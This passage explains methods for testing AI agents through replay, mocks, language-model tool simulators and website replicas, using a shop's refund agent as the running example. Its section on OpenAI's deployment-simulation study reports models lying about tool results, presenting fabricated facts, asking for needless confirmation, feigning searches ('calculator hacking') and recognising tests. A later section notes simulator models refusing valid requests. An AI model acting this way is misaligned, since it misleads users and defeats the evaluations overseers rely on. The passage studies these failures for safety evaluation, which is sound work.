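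## Recorded responses, mocks and service virtualization

An experimenter can avoid leaving traces on a live service by not calling it, but the agent still needs an answer to each request. A substitute is anything that answers requests in a test in place of a real service or person. The simplest substitute is a recording of the service's responses from the original run. Many toolmakers call playing back such a recording "replay".

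### Storing each response under a key

Recording tools often work at the network boundary, where requests leave the experimenter's machine. Mudasiru (2026), in *Deterministic Replay for AI Agent Systems*, describes a current example for agents called agrepl. It places a proxy, a program that all the agent's web traffic passes through, between the agent and the internet. For the shop's refund, the method works like this:

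1. In the original run, the agent asks the payment provider to refund $120. The proxy forwards the request, and the provider pays.
2. The proxy computes a key from the request, for example from its address and content, and stores the provider's response under that key.
3. In a later run, the agent sends the same request. The proxy computes the same key and returns the stored confirmation. The request never leaves the machine, so no money moves.

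agrepl's developer describes playback on the project's page as "a lookup, not a re-execution". Mudasiru ran 250 playbacks across five workloads with outbound network access blocked, and reports perfect fidelity and a 98.3% reduction in the median time per step. These playbacks repeated recorded runs, so the fidelity result doesn't apply to a run that departs from its recording.

The key determines which requests count as the same. If it includes too much, harmless differences prevent a match. OpenAI's service, for instance, generates new random identifiers for tool calls on every request, so the software described in Docker's *Deterministic AI Testing with Session Recording in cagent* converts them to a standard form before matching. Different requests can also get the same answer because the key includes too little. In the forum thread *Server replay with POST*, a user of the proxy mitmproxy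 set it to ignore the content of requests, and every request that submitted data got the first stored response.

Even an exact match can return the wrong response if the agent sends the same request twice. If the agent checks the ticket, closes it and checks again, the two checks are identical, but the first should return "open" and the second "closed". *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) numbers the calls instead, so the second check gets the second recorded response. The system raises an error if the agent makes more or fewer calls of one kind than were recorded, but it doesn't detect a change in order that leaves the counts the same.

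Recorded responses can also become outdated. For example, a login cookie that was valid during the original run may have expired by playback. According to mitmproxy's *Features* page, the program therefore shifts dates and expiry times in stored responses so that they are as far from the time of playback as they originally were from the time of recording.

A recording at the network boundary misses anything that happens inside the agent's process. Speakers in a talk published by AI Engineer give local document retrieval, built-in tools and the agent's memory as examples, and recommend recording what enters and leaves each component instead. A recording system can also record everything but play back only part of it. *NovaFabric* (2026) studied a system that returned stored responses for calls to the language model but sent tool calls to the real network. Only 2 of 10 workloads finished within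 300 seconds, and the other eight got stuck waiting for connections. If one of those tool calls had issued a refund, it could have paid a customer again.

### A changed action has no recorded answer

The shop's recording contains only the five tool calls from the original run. In the counterfactual branch, the agent offers a replacement and checks whether the warehouse has another grinder. That check wasn't made in the original run, so no stored response fits. The customer's recorded messages have the same limitation.

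In *The Log is the Agent* (2026), the key for a stored model response is a hash of the entire request, including the messages so far. Changing one action therefore changes the hash of every later request that includes that action in its history. The stored responses no longer match these requests, so the experimenter has to run the model live from then on, even if the agent later makes tool calls that were recorded.

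Runs can diverge quickly. In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) tested a small model on live websites, giving it a list of available actions at each step. To get pairs of runs that differed in one respect, they removed the action the model had chosen and let it choose again. The paired runs were no longer comparable after a single step, so a recording of the first would have been of little use for the second.

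Recordings work better when the task gives the agent few ways to depart from what was recorded. *WARC-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for agents that operate web pages, uses a single archive file for each test environment. Its tasks are short, such as entering text in a spreadsheet cell or picking a date, and each should lead to one final state of the page.

Some recording systems accept a changed step without letting it affect the agent. A second paper on the recording system, also titled *NovaFabric* (2026), describes an experimental mode for counterfactual runs. If the investigator replaces a model response, the rerun program receives the new one, but replacing a tool call changes only the saved record. That record would show the agent failing to react to the new result, when in fact the agent never received it.

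### Three ways to handle a missing response

*Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) argues that a fixed list of responses is not enough when an agent may make different calls, and that a test needs an explicit rule for calls that match no stored response. The main options are to stop the branch, return the closest stored response or call the live service. An experimenter can also have a language model write the missing response, but this introduces errors from the model.

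**Stopping** at an unrecorded request is the safest option for the outside world. The *Usage* guide for VCR.py, a Python recording library, describes a default mode that raises an error when a new request has no match in an existing recording. Stopping can, however, introduce selection bias. Suppose the shop tries a cheaper model on the recorded ticket in 20 branches. Twelve make only recorded calls and settle the complaint, while eight make a new request and stop. Counting only the finished branches gives a success rate of 100%, but the true rate for all 20 could be anywhere from 60% to 100%. The finished branches are also the ones that behaved most like the original run, so the effect of changing the model may be larger than it looks.

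If a request matches no recording, the whole branch has to stop, not only the request. Playwright, the browser-testing tool described in *Mock APIs*, aborts a request unless its address, method and submitted content match a recorded request. An agent may mistake the aborted request for a network failure and try again or apologize to the customer. The branch would then measure how the agent handles an outage that never happened.

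**Returning the closest match** keeps the branch running but hides the fact that no stored response matches the request. If the agent offers a partial refund of $60, the closest stored response confirms a refund of $120. The agent may then tell the customer to expect $120, which makes the branch end much like the factual one. Or it may notice the discrepancy and investigate a problem that exists only in the test. The first error makes different actions look more alike than they are. agrepl's roadmap includes fuzzy, AI-based request matching, which would find more matches and increase this risk.

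**Calling the live service** gives a real response but can also cause a real effect. *Replay a failure and fork it*, ZenML's guide to its replay tool for agents, warns that under the default setting a replayed refund call "refunds the card again". Playwright's *Class Page.RouteFromHAROptions* lists a more limited option, which sends only requests missing from the recording to the network. Even if a call only reads data, its answer comes from a different time than the recording. The recorded order dates from the day of the complaint, but a live stock check shows today's stock, so the agent may face a combination of facts that never existed at the same time.

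ZenML's developers recommend running the unchanged recording first and trusting a changed run only if the unchanged run reproduces the original. This is a good check, and it works like a factual branch. They also conclude that any difference between the reproduction and the changed run is then due to the change, but this is true only if the changed run gets accurate answers to its new requests, which a successful reproduction can't establish.

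### Stubs, mocks and virtualized services

An engineer can also write the responses in advance instead of recording them. Software testers call any stand-in for a real component a test double, and they distinguish several types. Strictly, a mock is a test double that checks whether the program makes the calls the tester expected. Outside the table below, "mock" has its broader meaning of any scripted imitation.

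| Type | Does it hold state? | Does it check calls? | Does it produce errors? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stub | No | No | Only scripted ones |
| Mock in the strict sense | Usually not | Yes, against expectations set before the test | Only scripted ones |
| Spy | Usually not | It records them for checking afterwards | Only scripted ones |
| Fake, such as a small database in memory | Yes | No | Those that its simplified logic allows |
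| Virtualized service | Usually | If the tester configures it to | Yes, often including slow responses and overload |

A recording is in effect a stub with real answers. Service virtualization goes further by emulating a whole service that the program depends on. Engineers can build the emulation from the service's specification or from records of its traffic. *Mining Service Behavior for Stateful Service Emulation* (2025) finds that earlier traffic-based methods, which look up the closest recorded request, are slow on large records and can't answer accurately for a stateful service.

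A stateless emulation is enough surprisingly often. *Opaque Service Virtualisation* (2016), which reports on a tool used at customers' sites, gives three cases: the service itself has no state, the test never repeats a request whose answer should have changed, or the test doesn't need accurate answers. The shop's returns policy fits the first case because looking it up doesn't change it, but its stock level fits none of them if the test includes a sale.

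### Selling the last grinder twice

Suppose the shop has one coffee grinder left, and two customers, Ana and Ben, have each received a broken one. The agent offers each of them a replacement in the same run, and both accept. A stateless mock returns "1 in stock" to every stock check and "confirmed" to every order.

| Agent's request | Stateless mock | Service that keeps a stock count |
|---|---|---|
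| Check stock for Ana | 1 in stock | 1 in stock |
| Order a grinder for Ana | Confirmed | Confirmed, and the count falls to 0 |
| Check stock for Ben | 1 in stock | Out of stock |
| Order a grinder for Ben | Confirmed | Rejected, if the agent tries it |

With the mock, both complaints appear to end with the sale intact. In reality, the agent has sold the same grinder twice, and Ben would not get one. If the manager compares replacements with refunds, which keep neither sale, the mock shows an advantage of two sales when the true advantage is one. The mock also gives an agent that ignores stock the same score as one that checks it carefully, so a developer would see no reason to prefer the careful agent.

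Restoring a checkpoint between branches doesn't prevent the error, because it arises within a single run. The fix is to give the mock a stock count and to save and restore it with the rest of the environment.

### What scripted services leave out

The stock count is easy to add once someone thinks of it. Scripted services usually leave out other features of real ones, and each omission favors some actions over others. The table shows which actions each omission favors, assuming a mock that answers every request immediately and successfully.

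| Omission | Comparison it distorts | Action that looks too good |
|---|---|---|
| Latency | Contacting three warehouses before replying, or replying at once | Contacting the warehouses, because the customer never has to wait |
| Rate limits | Asking the courier for news every second, or once an hour | Asking every second, because the courier never refuses |
| Partial failure | A replacement that needs four calls, or a refund that needs one | The replacement, because no call fails and leaves the others half done |
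| Fraud checks | A refund to a new card, or store credit | The refund, because nobody holds it for review |
| Changes by other customers | Asking the customer before reserving a grinder, or reserving it first | Asking first, because nobody else buys the grinder in the meantime |

These distortions can be large even when each real call is fairly reliable. Suppose each call fails 5% of the time, independently of the others, and the agent doesn't retry. The single-call refund succeeds 95% of the time and the four-call replacement about 81%. The mock gives 100% for both, hiding a difference of about 14 percentage points. It also makes an agent that verifies each step look wasteful, because the extra calls never find anything wrong.

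If both branches make the same calls, the omissions affect them about equally, and much of the error cancels when the investigator compares them. Both success rates will still be too high. The bias can also go the other way. For example, if a mock returns an error for every request its author didn't foresee, an unusual action will look worse than it is.

### Testing whether the agent's own behavior changed

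These objections matter less if the question is about the agent rather than the world. A regression test checks whether a change to a program has broken something that used to work. If the shop's engineers add a limit on refunds, they want to know whether the agent's software now blocks an excessive refund it once allowed. They don't need to know how the customer would have reacted. It helps that the mock always gives the same answers, because any difference in the agent's behavior can't come from the service.

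Chawla and Koul built tests of this kind from six small recorded incidents. In one, a refund tool used the order number as the refund amount. In another, a request to trade about $1,000 worth of shares led to the sale of 1,000 shares, worth about $190,000. Each test plays back the model's first response, which contains the faulty request, and then runs the tool and the final model call live with the new code. All six tests failed on the original code and passed once the tool had a safeguard.

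The results depend heavily on which parts run live. Chawla and Koul also tried playing back every call, including the tool's. The oversized refund then appeared whether or not the safeguard existed, because the new code never ran. To compare the two designs further, they generated 192 small alterations of the corrected tools. The partly live tests caught 51, and full playback caught none. Of the 141 that the partly live tests missed, 110 could not have been caught by any test built from these recordings, mostly because the recorded input never reached the altered code or didn't trigger a different decision. The other 31 changed details that the tests were designed to ignore. None of the 141 let the recorded unsafe action through.

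These results show that the method works on cases built for it. The model calls were simulated, and the researchers wrote the incidents, safeguards and checks together. Chawla and Koul point out that a live refund tool would also have to run against a sandbox, because their recordings don't contain its side effects.

A regression test becomes misleading if the real service changes and the mock doesn't. Suppose the payment provider starts returning "pending" for refunds it used to mark "completed". The mock keeps returning "completed", and the agent keeps passing tests while telling real customers that their money has arrived. A contract test limits this drift by sending the same requests to the mock and the real service and comparing the responses. It should compare field names, allowed values and error codes, not details such as dates that are bound to differ. When it fails, engineers update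 the mock. For recordings, VCR.py has a mode that ignores stored responses and records everything again.

If the shop runs its contract tests once a week, the mock can be wrong for up to a week before anyone notices. The tests also cover only the requests their author included, in states the shop can safely create. The shop can compare the mock's response to a small refund with the response from the provider's test system, but that system may not apply the fraud checks applied to real refunds.

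### Finding the counterfactual in old logs

A large log may already contain the alternative action, taken with a different customer. Li, Chu and colleagues (2010) used this idea on Yahoo's front page in *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms*, which develops a method sketched in *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (2010). They call the method replay, but it only selects past events and restores nothing.

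For some visitors, Yahoo picked the featured article at random and logged what it knew about the visitor, which article it showed and whether the visitor clicked. To evaluate a new policy for choosing articles, the method goes through this log and asks which article the policy would have picked for each visitor. If the policy picks the article that the visitor actually saw, the event stays in. Otherwise the method discards it. The estimate is

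estimated click rate = clicks in the kept events / number of kept events

Every click in this estimate comes from a real person, so no simulator can bias it. The log chose each article uniformly at random from m options, so each event has a 1/m chance of being kept, whatever the visitor is like, and the kept visitors are a random sample of all visitors. Li and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased if the log is long enough to supply a fixed number of kept events, which takes m times as many logged events on average. With a log of fixed length, the number of kept events is random and the estimate can be slightly biased. For a policy that doesn't learn as it goes, the error shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the log's length.

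The test used about 40 million events and about 20 articles at a time, so roughly 2 million would match a given policy. The policy's estimated click rates were very close to its live click rates on each day of the test.

The method depends on the logged choices being random. If the shop's agent had offered replacements mainly to calm customers, the kept cases would mostly involve calm customers, and replacements would look better than they are. The events must also be independent. At Yahoo, people who kept seeing the same article probably became less likely to click on it, so the researchers counted consecutive views as one. In the shop, two customers who want the last grinder affect each other's outcomes, and the method doesn't correct for that.

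The greatest difficulty for agents is the length of their runs. A recommendation is one choice, but an agent's later situation depends on its earlier actions, so a logged run shows how a new policy would have fared only if the two agree at every step. With 10 equally likely actions and five steps, the probability of a full match is

(1/10)⁵ = 1/100,000

A log of a million runs would then contain about ten usable ones. With ten steps, the shop would need ten billion runs to expect one match.

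The manager's question about the replacement is easier to answer because it changes only one action and leaves the agent's policy the same before and after. A logged run therefore has to match only at that step. If the agent chose at random among ten actions there, one run in ten would be usable. But the shop would have to let the agent make these random choices with real customers, and some of them would be treated badly as a result. The actions also have to come from a short list, because two offers written by a language model will almost never match word for word. If the shop counts every offer of a replacement as the same action, it can no longer tell a well-worded offer from a clumsy one.

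## Language models that simulate tools and services

Recordings, scripted mocks and old logs have no response to an action that nobody recorded or foresaw, but a second language model can always write one. This model, the simulator, receives the agent's tool calls in place of the real service and returns text formatted as a tool result, so no money moves and no email is sent. The UK AI Security Institute used a tool simulator to study an incident that it could not rerun. However, a simulator can produce a convincing stock count without having any information about the stock.

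### What the simulator needs

In the shop's counterfactual branch, the agent asks whether the warehouse has another coffee grinder. How much of the answer the simulator can get right depends on what the engineers give it.

| The simulator receives | It can get right | It still has to guess |
|---|---|---|
| The tool's schema, a formal description of its inputs and outputs | The format of the reply | Every value in the reply |
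| The earlier calls and results | Facts the agent has already seen, such as the $120 price | Anything the agent has not looked up |
| The current state of the service | The stock count at that moment | How the service changes the count after an order |
| The service's code, or read access to its data | The service's own rules and records | Whatever depends on systems outside them |

Alibaba's Qwen team trained a model for this job on more than 10 million recorded runs in real environments, including terminals, websites and phone apps. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), which describes the model, names irreversible operations as one reason to simulate. At step k, the model predicts the observation

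ôₖ = f(c, a₁, o₁, …, aₖ₋₁, oₖ₋₁, aₖ)

where c is a prompt that lists the available actions and the starting state. The prompt can also contain example exchanges and conditions to simulate. One prompt for a terminal, for instance, asks for a software installation that fails because the disk is full. An experimenter can use such conditions to produce failures that a real service rarely returns.

Other simulators receive much less information. The one in *PhGPO* (2026) receives the task, a shortened history of recent calls, and the tool's description and arguments. It is meant to return a "plausible response". It has no stored stock count, for example, so if an early stock check drops out of the shortened history, the simulator may give a different number when the agent checks again.

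Engineers can limit made-up responses by combining the model with real recordings. In *Firefly* (2026), a model compares each new call with recorded ones and, if one has the same meaning, returns its recorded output unchanged. Of the responses that reached the agent, 78.9% were byte-identical to real outputs. If no retrieved recording has the same meaning as the call, the agent gets an error. This prevents the worst made-up responses but leaves many counterfactual branches without an answer.

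*ParaAgent* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulates services in three layers. Fixed rules check each request and sometimes inject errors such as rate limits, a model trained on 241,949 real request-response pairs writes the reply, and a cache stores both real and simulated responses for reuse. Reuse saves computation and keeps repeated answers consistent, but the cache can also return an invented stock count as if it were a recording, even after a sale that should have changed the count.

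### Forecasting misbehavior from real conversations

OpenAI has tested how well a partial replay predicts what a new model will do in public use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe the method, which has five steps:

1. Sample real conversations with an earlier model at random, with identifying details removed.
2. Keep each conversation up to one of the user's messages, and discard the rest. The part that remains is the prefix.
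3. Have the unreleased candidate model write the next response.
4. Have another model grade the responses for known kinds of misbehavior. The share it flags is the forecast.
5. After the release, apply the same graders to real conversations with the new model, and compare.

A prefix is a checkpoint of the conversation that doesn't include the state of anything outside it. The candidate adds only one response, so there is no need to simulate the user's reply. The forecast is an average over many conversations and doesn't predict the outcome of any particular one.

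The study covered about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from the releases of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. One baseline used prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. In the categories it covered, 13 rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one release to the next. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these changes (92%) and the baseline seven (54%). In three of its six misses, the baseline gave no direction because its prompts produced no extremist content. With smaller changes included, the simulation was right on 20 of 27 changes and the baseline on 16.

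A forecast that rates won't change is harder to beat. For GPT-5.4, the simulation scored better than this forecast in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse, by a margin well within chance. Many rates had barely changed since GPT-5.2. The simulation was closer in eight of the 11 categories where the rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in three of the other nine. Developers don't know before release which rates will change, so they can't use these results to choose between the two forecasts for a given category.

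Four of the 20 categories show how much the quality varied. The figures are cases per 100,000 responses. The GPT-5.2 column is also the forecast that assumes no change.

| Misbehavior | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, simulated forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Presenting fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
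| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The researchers fixed the forecasts before looking at GPT-5.4's real rates, although after its release. They later corrected mistakes in both baselines.

### Splitting the error between prefixes and environment

In calculator hacking, a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched for something. It first appeared in GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues found in retrospect that an automated audit of simulated conversations would have caught it before that release. For GPT-5.4, however, the simulation predicted that the rate would fall, but it rose to about 21 times the forecast. A forecast of no change would have been off by a factor of about three.

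To locate the source of such errors, the researchers also ran GPT-5.4 on prefixes from its own conversations. Write r(5.4→5.2) for the rate of a misbehavior when GPT-5.4 continues conversations from GPT-5.2, r(5.4→5.4) for the rate when it continues its own, and r(5.4) for the real rate. The error of the forecast is then a product of two factors:

r(5.4) / r(5.4→5.2) = [r(5.4) / r(5.4→5.4)] × [r(5.4→5.4) / r(5.4→5.2)]

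The first factor, the environment error, comes from differences between the test system and the real product, since the model and the source of the conversations are the same on both sides of the ratio. The second, the prefix error, comes from using conversations with an older model. The two errors can cancel and make the forecast right by accident, as when the test system halves a rate and the older conversations double it.

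The largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking, came mostly from differences between the test environment and the real one. If the environments had matched perfectly, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers mainly suspect an ordinary engineering fault, since fixed by OpenAI, in which the test generated responses through a different pipeline from the real product. Restoring a conversation also doesn't restore the outside state that tools depend on, which is a harder problem to fix. No language model simulated the tools in these ChatGPT experiments, so the 21-fold error doesn't measure how well tool simulators work.

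Prefixes matter more to outsiders, who can't use OpenAI's private logs. The average error was a factor of 2.44 with prefixes from WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, and 1.75 with recent private data. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) analyzed a slightly larger set of models and found errors about 37 times larger in the six categories most connected with agents' work than in the others. About two thirds of the WildChat conversations they used had at most two user messages, so the data contains little of the long tool use in which an agent might misreport its work.

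### Whether the model recognizes a test

A forecast is also unreliable if the model recognizes that it is being tested (evaluation awareness) and behaves better as a result. Williams and colleagues measured this awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways.

| Measure | Real conversations | Traditional evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| A separate copy of GPT-5.2 classifies the conversation as a test | 5.38% | 98.9–100% |
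| The model's written reasoning mentions a test of its alignment | 0.018% | 1.20–26.80%, in alignment tests |
| The model reasons about how others oversee or grade it | 0.12% | 0.84–76.0% |

In the simulated deployments, all three rates were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real conversations. The classifier appeared to rely mostly on obvious signs of a test, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py". A prefix from a real conversation usually has no such signs, so the model is less likely to be behaving well because it has detected a test. However, a model can treat a situation as real even when the tool responses are wrong.

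### Simulated tools for a coding agent

A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls that read or change files and contact other systems. Letting an unreleased model do this on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had GPT-5.4 simulate the tools. They used about 120,000 runs in which OpenAI employees had worked with Codex, the company's coding agent, and they still had the full state of the code for each run. GPT-5.4 was the agent in the original runs, and GPT-5.5 replaced it in the simulated ones.

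The simulator had four added resources:

- **The original run.** An identical call can get its original result, and a similar call can get an adapted one. The simulator can also reproduce outages from the original run, which matters because unexpected tool failures often lead to misbehavior.
- **The code as it stood at the time.** The simulator can run commands on this copy and return the actual output, provided that they need no network or other outside state.
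- **A database of calls and responses from other conversations.** This provides examples of what each tool's responses look like.
- **Read-only access to network services.** The simulator can look up what a request would probably have returned.

Much of this is not strictly simulation. The first resource allows playback, and the second restores part of the environment and runs commands in it. The fourth, like any live lookup, can introduce facts from the wrong day.

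To test realism, another instance of GPT-5.4 acted as a discriminator. It was given the shared beginning of a run and two continuations in random order, one real and one with simulated tools, and had to pick the real one. It chose the simulated continuation 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of the added resources. With all four resources, this rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from random guessing.

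These percentages measure how often one model mistook a simulated continuation for a real one, not the share of tool responses that were correct. A weak discriminator would also push the figure towards 50%, although the researchers tried to prevent this by improving the simulator and the discriminator in turn over eight rounds. Where GPT-5.5 took an action that GPT-5.4 had not, the original run contained no real response to compare with the simulated one.

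The researchers also reran GPT-5.4 on its own runs with simulated tools, and its rates of misaligned behavior were similar to those with real tools. This is better evidence than the discriminator's choices because it concerns what the agent did. It supports forecasts of average rates for a model that behaves much like the original. The researchers note that the original run is less useful to the simulator when a model takes a very different path.

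### Plausible responses and correct ones

Suppose the warehouse had no grinders left on the day of the complaint, so the real service would have returned "0 in stock", but the simulator returns "3 in stock". A discriminator would have no basis for rejecting this response, because the format is right and the real service returned the same answer on many other days. The branch then ends with a sale that could not have happened.

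Read access to the warehouse's records would correct this error. Other errors survive any amount of data about what actually happened. Suppose the payment provider holds half of all card refunds for review, and also half of all payouts as store credit. In the actual run, the customer's card refund went through at once. The manager asks whether a payout as store credit would have gone through too. Two different systems fit the provider's records:

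- Both checks look at the same features of the customer, so anyone who passes one check passes the other.
- The two checks look for opposite features, so anyone who passes one check fails the other.

In the first case the payout would have gone through, and in the second the provider would have held it. The logs look the same in both, because no customer received both payments in the same situation. A simulator that has learned these logs perfectly will approve the payout half the time, which matches the overall rate but doesn't answer the manager's question.

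*Counterfactual World Models* (2026) proves that a model trained only on what happened can't determine what would have happened in the same event under a different action, however much data it has and however accurate it is. Two systems can have the same distribution of outcomes for every action but differ in which outcomes belong to the same event. No test on ordinary data can distinguish them, including a discriminator's comparison of real and simulated runs.

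The paper's own example, a boat that a hidden current pushes off course, has a partial solution. The boat's observed position reveals something about the current. If the current and the steering act as separate forces over a short time, a good estimate for another heading a′ is

outcome under a′ ≈ observed outcome + predicted outcome under a′ − predicted outcome under a

where a is the heading the boat actually took. On four simulated physical systems, this correction raised the share of the variation in counterfactual outcomes that the model explained from 38–46% to 86–96%. Some delays might behave like the current. If a strike held up an express parcel by two days, it may have held up a standard parcel by about as long. But the method can fail where outcomes jump, as when two objects collide, and services often produce jumps. An item is in stock or sold out, and a refund goes through or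 does not.

An investigator who only needs an average can accept more error in single responses, provided that the simulator gives each response about as often as the real service would in the same situation. In *Gecko* (2026), a language model judged from an agent's run whether the task had succeeded. It recognized 96.7% of the successes when the tools were real and 91.3% when they were simulated, and 87.5% of the failures in both cases. The simulated responses preserved most of the information needed to judge success, but this doesn't show that they matched the real ones.

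### Rebuilding the state before a real call

A direct test of correctness needs a real response to the same request in the same state. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) carried out such a test in *MCP-Persona* for personal apps, which are hard to test openly because each call depends on somebody's account. They first sent many calls, including deliberately invalid ones, to the real apps from test accounts. A language model then used the results to write a Python program for each tool, and these programs, rather than the model, answer calls in the simulation. The programs read and change a saved file of the user's chats, calendars and contacts, so an experimenter can restore the simulated service like any other part of the environment.

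A fair comparison has to separate faulty logic from missing data. A simulator might reject a message to a colleague only because its file doesn't list that colleague. Wang and colleagues therefore took 50 real calls to the workplace app Lark, half of which had succeeded and half of which had failed. For each call, they worked out the state that must have existed just before it and loaded that state into the simulator.

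The programs matched the real app on success or failure in 47 of the 50 cases (94%). A simulator built from the documentation alone matched it in 29 (58%). That simulator rejected 13 of the 25 valid calls, in part because it applied restrictions that the real app doesn't have, and accepted eight of the 25 invalid ones. Documentation often leaves out a service's implicit rules and error handling, which the researchers could discover only by calling the real apps.

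Agreeing on whether a call succeeded is a weaker standard than returning an identical response. On METEOR, which measures how closely two texts match on a scale from 0 to 1, the programs' responses scored 0.87 and the documentation-based ones 0.32. The sample is small, so the true rate of agreement could plausibly be from 84% to 98%. The researchers also loaded a correct state before every call, so errors could not build up over a long run.

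### The right reply with the wrong state

A simulated service must keep correct records as well as give correct replies, because later replies depend on those records. *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) scored replies and changes to the records separately, on 400 tool calls from 167 small software environments. For each call, the model received the exact state beforehand, the call and the tool's code, and had to predict the reply and every change to the state. The correct answers came from running the code. An experimenter simulating someone else's service would rarely have all of this information.

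Seven models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, predicted the state correctly at least 99% of the time when a call changed nothing, but only 10% to 23% of the time when it changed something. On a larger set of 1,300 calls, accuracy was 53% to 81% for calls that made one change and 1% to 6% for calls that made five. Accuracy does not always fall as the number of changes rises, because some calls with many changes are easy to predict. For example, blocking ten consecutive dates in a calendar repeats one simple change ten times.

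The replies were often much more accurate than the underlying states. For calls with five changes, the model GLM-5 wrote exactly the right reply 90% of the time but got the state right 2% of the time, so at least 88% of these calls had a correct reply but an incorrect state.

In the shop, the simulator might return "refund completed" but fail to mark the order as refunded. The agent could then look up the order, find no refund and issue another. An investigator might blame the agent for the double payment, although the simulator caused it. Even a much more accurate simulator, one that updated the state correctly 90% of the time with independent errors, would get ten updates in a row right only about 35% of the time.

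The models also refused valid requests for false reasons. In one case, a model responded that a task was already completed, although the state listed it as "in progress". In another, a call submitted three wildlife observations made more than eleven days apart. One model rejected them as duplicates from within the same minute, and three others rejected valid latitudes as invalid. Such refusals make an action look worse than it is.

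Under the strict scoring, a single wrong timestamp makes the whole state count as wrong, and a model can't predict what a clock will show. But timestamps and other values that depend on running the code appeared in only 23% to 28% of the failures on calls with three or more changes. Even with extended reasoning, the models got only 19% to 25% of the changed states right, though newer models may do better.

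If the code and the state are available, running the code is safer than having a model predict the result. OpenAI's simulator does this for commands that need no network. MCP-Persona extends the idea to services whose code is private by having a model write each program once, after which ordinary software runs it.

There will still be some responses that nobody can execute, look up or play back. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) recommends reporting uncertainty or bounds in such cases, instead of a single confident answer. If the warehouse's records for that day no longer exist, the shop can run the branch many times with the grinder in stock and many times with it sold out. If the agent settles the complaint and keeps the sale in 80% of the in-stock runs but only 10% of the sold-out runs, the effect of offering a replacement depends mostly on whether the grinder was in stock,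 which the shop can no longer check. If the two figures were 80% and 75%, the missing stock count would hardly affect the result.

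## Self-hosted replicas of websites

A replica is a self-hosted copy of a real website or app that the experimenter can reset. Using one avoids much of the guessing a language model has to do when it simulates a service whose real responses nobody can look up. The replica is ordinary software with its own database, so an order placed on one page appears on the next, and the stock count falls when the agent buys something. Replicas suit agents that click and type in a browser or on a phone screen, because these agents need whole pages rather than single responses.

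### Why live websites resist replay

Suppose the shop's purchasing agent orders coffee grinders from a supplier's website. An engineer can restore the agent's browser, including its cookies and open tabs, but not the supplier's stock, prices or page design. A branch that runs a month later may therefore start from a very different version of the site.

WebVoyager is a collection of 643 test tasks on 15 live websites, and Online-Mind2Web has 300 tasks on 136. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *WebHarbor*, found that website changes had made 22% of the WebVoyager tasks outdated. Bot detection, which tries to keep out automated visitors, blocked about 38% of the Online-Mind2Web tasks. When they compared three agents on Online-Mind2Web, only 139 of the 300 tasks gave a valid result for all three.

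Content drift is the gradual change in a live site's content, layout and functions. Akkil, Allaham and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence WebVoyager*, checked all the WebVoyager tasks by hand and found more than 75 with fixed dates, many of them already past. One team of testers had moved the dates forward by eight months, while many others didn't explain what they had done. A later date can make a task longer, because the agent has to click through more pages of a calendar to reach it. What a site shows also varies with the visitor's location. ESPN shows or hides some sports depending on the country, and European visitors get cookie banners that others may not.

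Some sites, including Amazon, only sometimes show a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to stop automated visitors). If one appears in the counterfactual branch but not in the factual one, the changed action may look worse than it is. But if the action caused the CAPTCHA, for example by sending many searches in quick succession, the CAPTCHA should count as part of the action's effect. The experimenter usually can't tell whether the site reacted to this branch or to earlier ones.

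Testers also disagree about how to treat blocked and outdated tasks. Some count a task blocked by a CAPTCHA as a failure. The makers of one agent removed 55 tasks as impossible, but Akkil and colleagues judged many of them merely difficult. OpenAI reported a success rate of 87% for its Operator agent on WebVoyager, while Akkil and colleagues measured 68.6% on their revised version. That version also replaced some easy tasks with harder ones, so consistent testing rules don't explain the whole difference.

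### From open-source software to rebuilt websites

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *WebArena*, avoided these problems by hosting the websites themselves. They set up an online shop, a discussion forum, a code-hosting site and a shop-management system, along with tools such as a map and a copy of Wikipedia. They used the kind of open-source software that real sites run on and filled it with samples of real data. Scripts reset each site to the same initial state.

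Their code-hosting site runs the actual GitLab software, so many functions work even if no test task uses them. Companies such as Amazon keep their websites' code private, so engineers have to rebuild the sites from the outside. REAL, which Garg and colleagues released in 2025, contains rebuilt versions of 11 well-known sites. *WAREX* (Kara, Faisal and Nath, 2025) describes some of them, including Omnizon, modeled on Amazon, and Udriver, modeled on Uber. Agents in REAL start logged in.

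WebHarbor, released in November 2026, has 153 replicas and 3,518 tasks. Fifty-seven people built it in about five months, using coding agents to write the software. About 32% of the tasks require a login, and 36% change stored data, for example by booking a tour or placing an order.

### How engineers build, seed and reset a replica

WebHarbor's method has five main steps:

1. A coding agent explores the live site in a real browser and records its pages, links, forms and appearance.
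2. The coding agent writes a web application with a similar layout, using images from the site or similar ones from public sources.
3. It seeds the database, which means filling it with products, user accounts, past orders and other records.
4. It works through each test task in the browser and adds whatever is missing, such as a page, a form or a product.
5. It saves the finished database as a seed file. A reset puts this file back in place of the database that the agent has changed.

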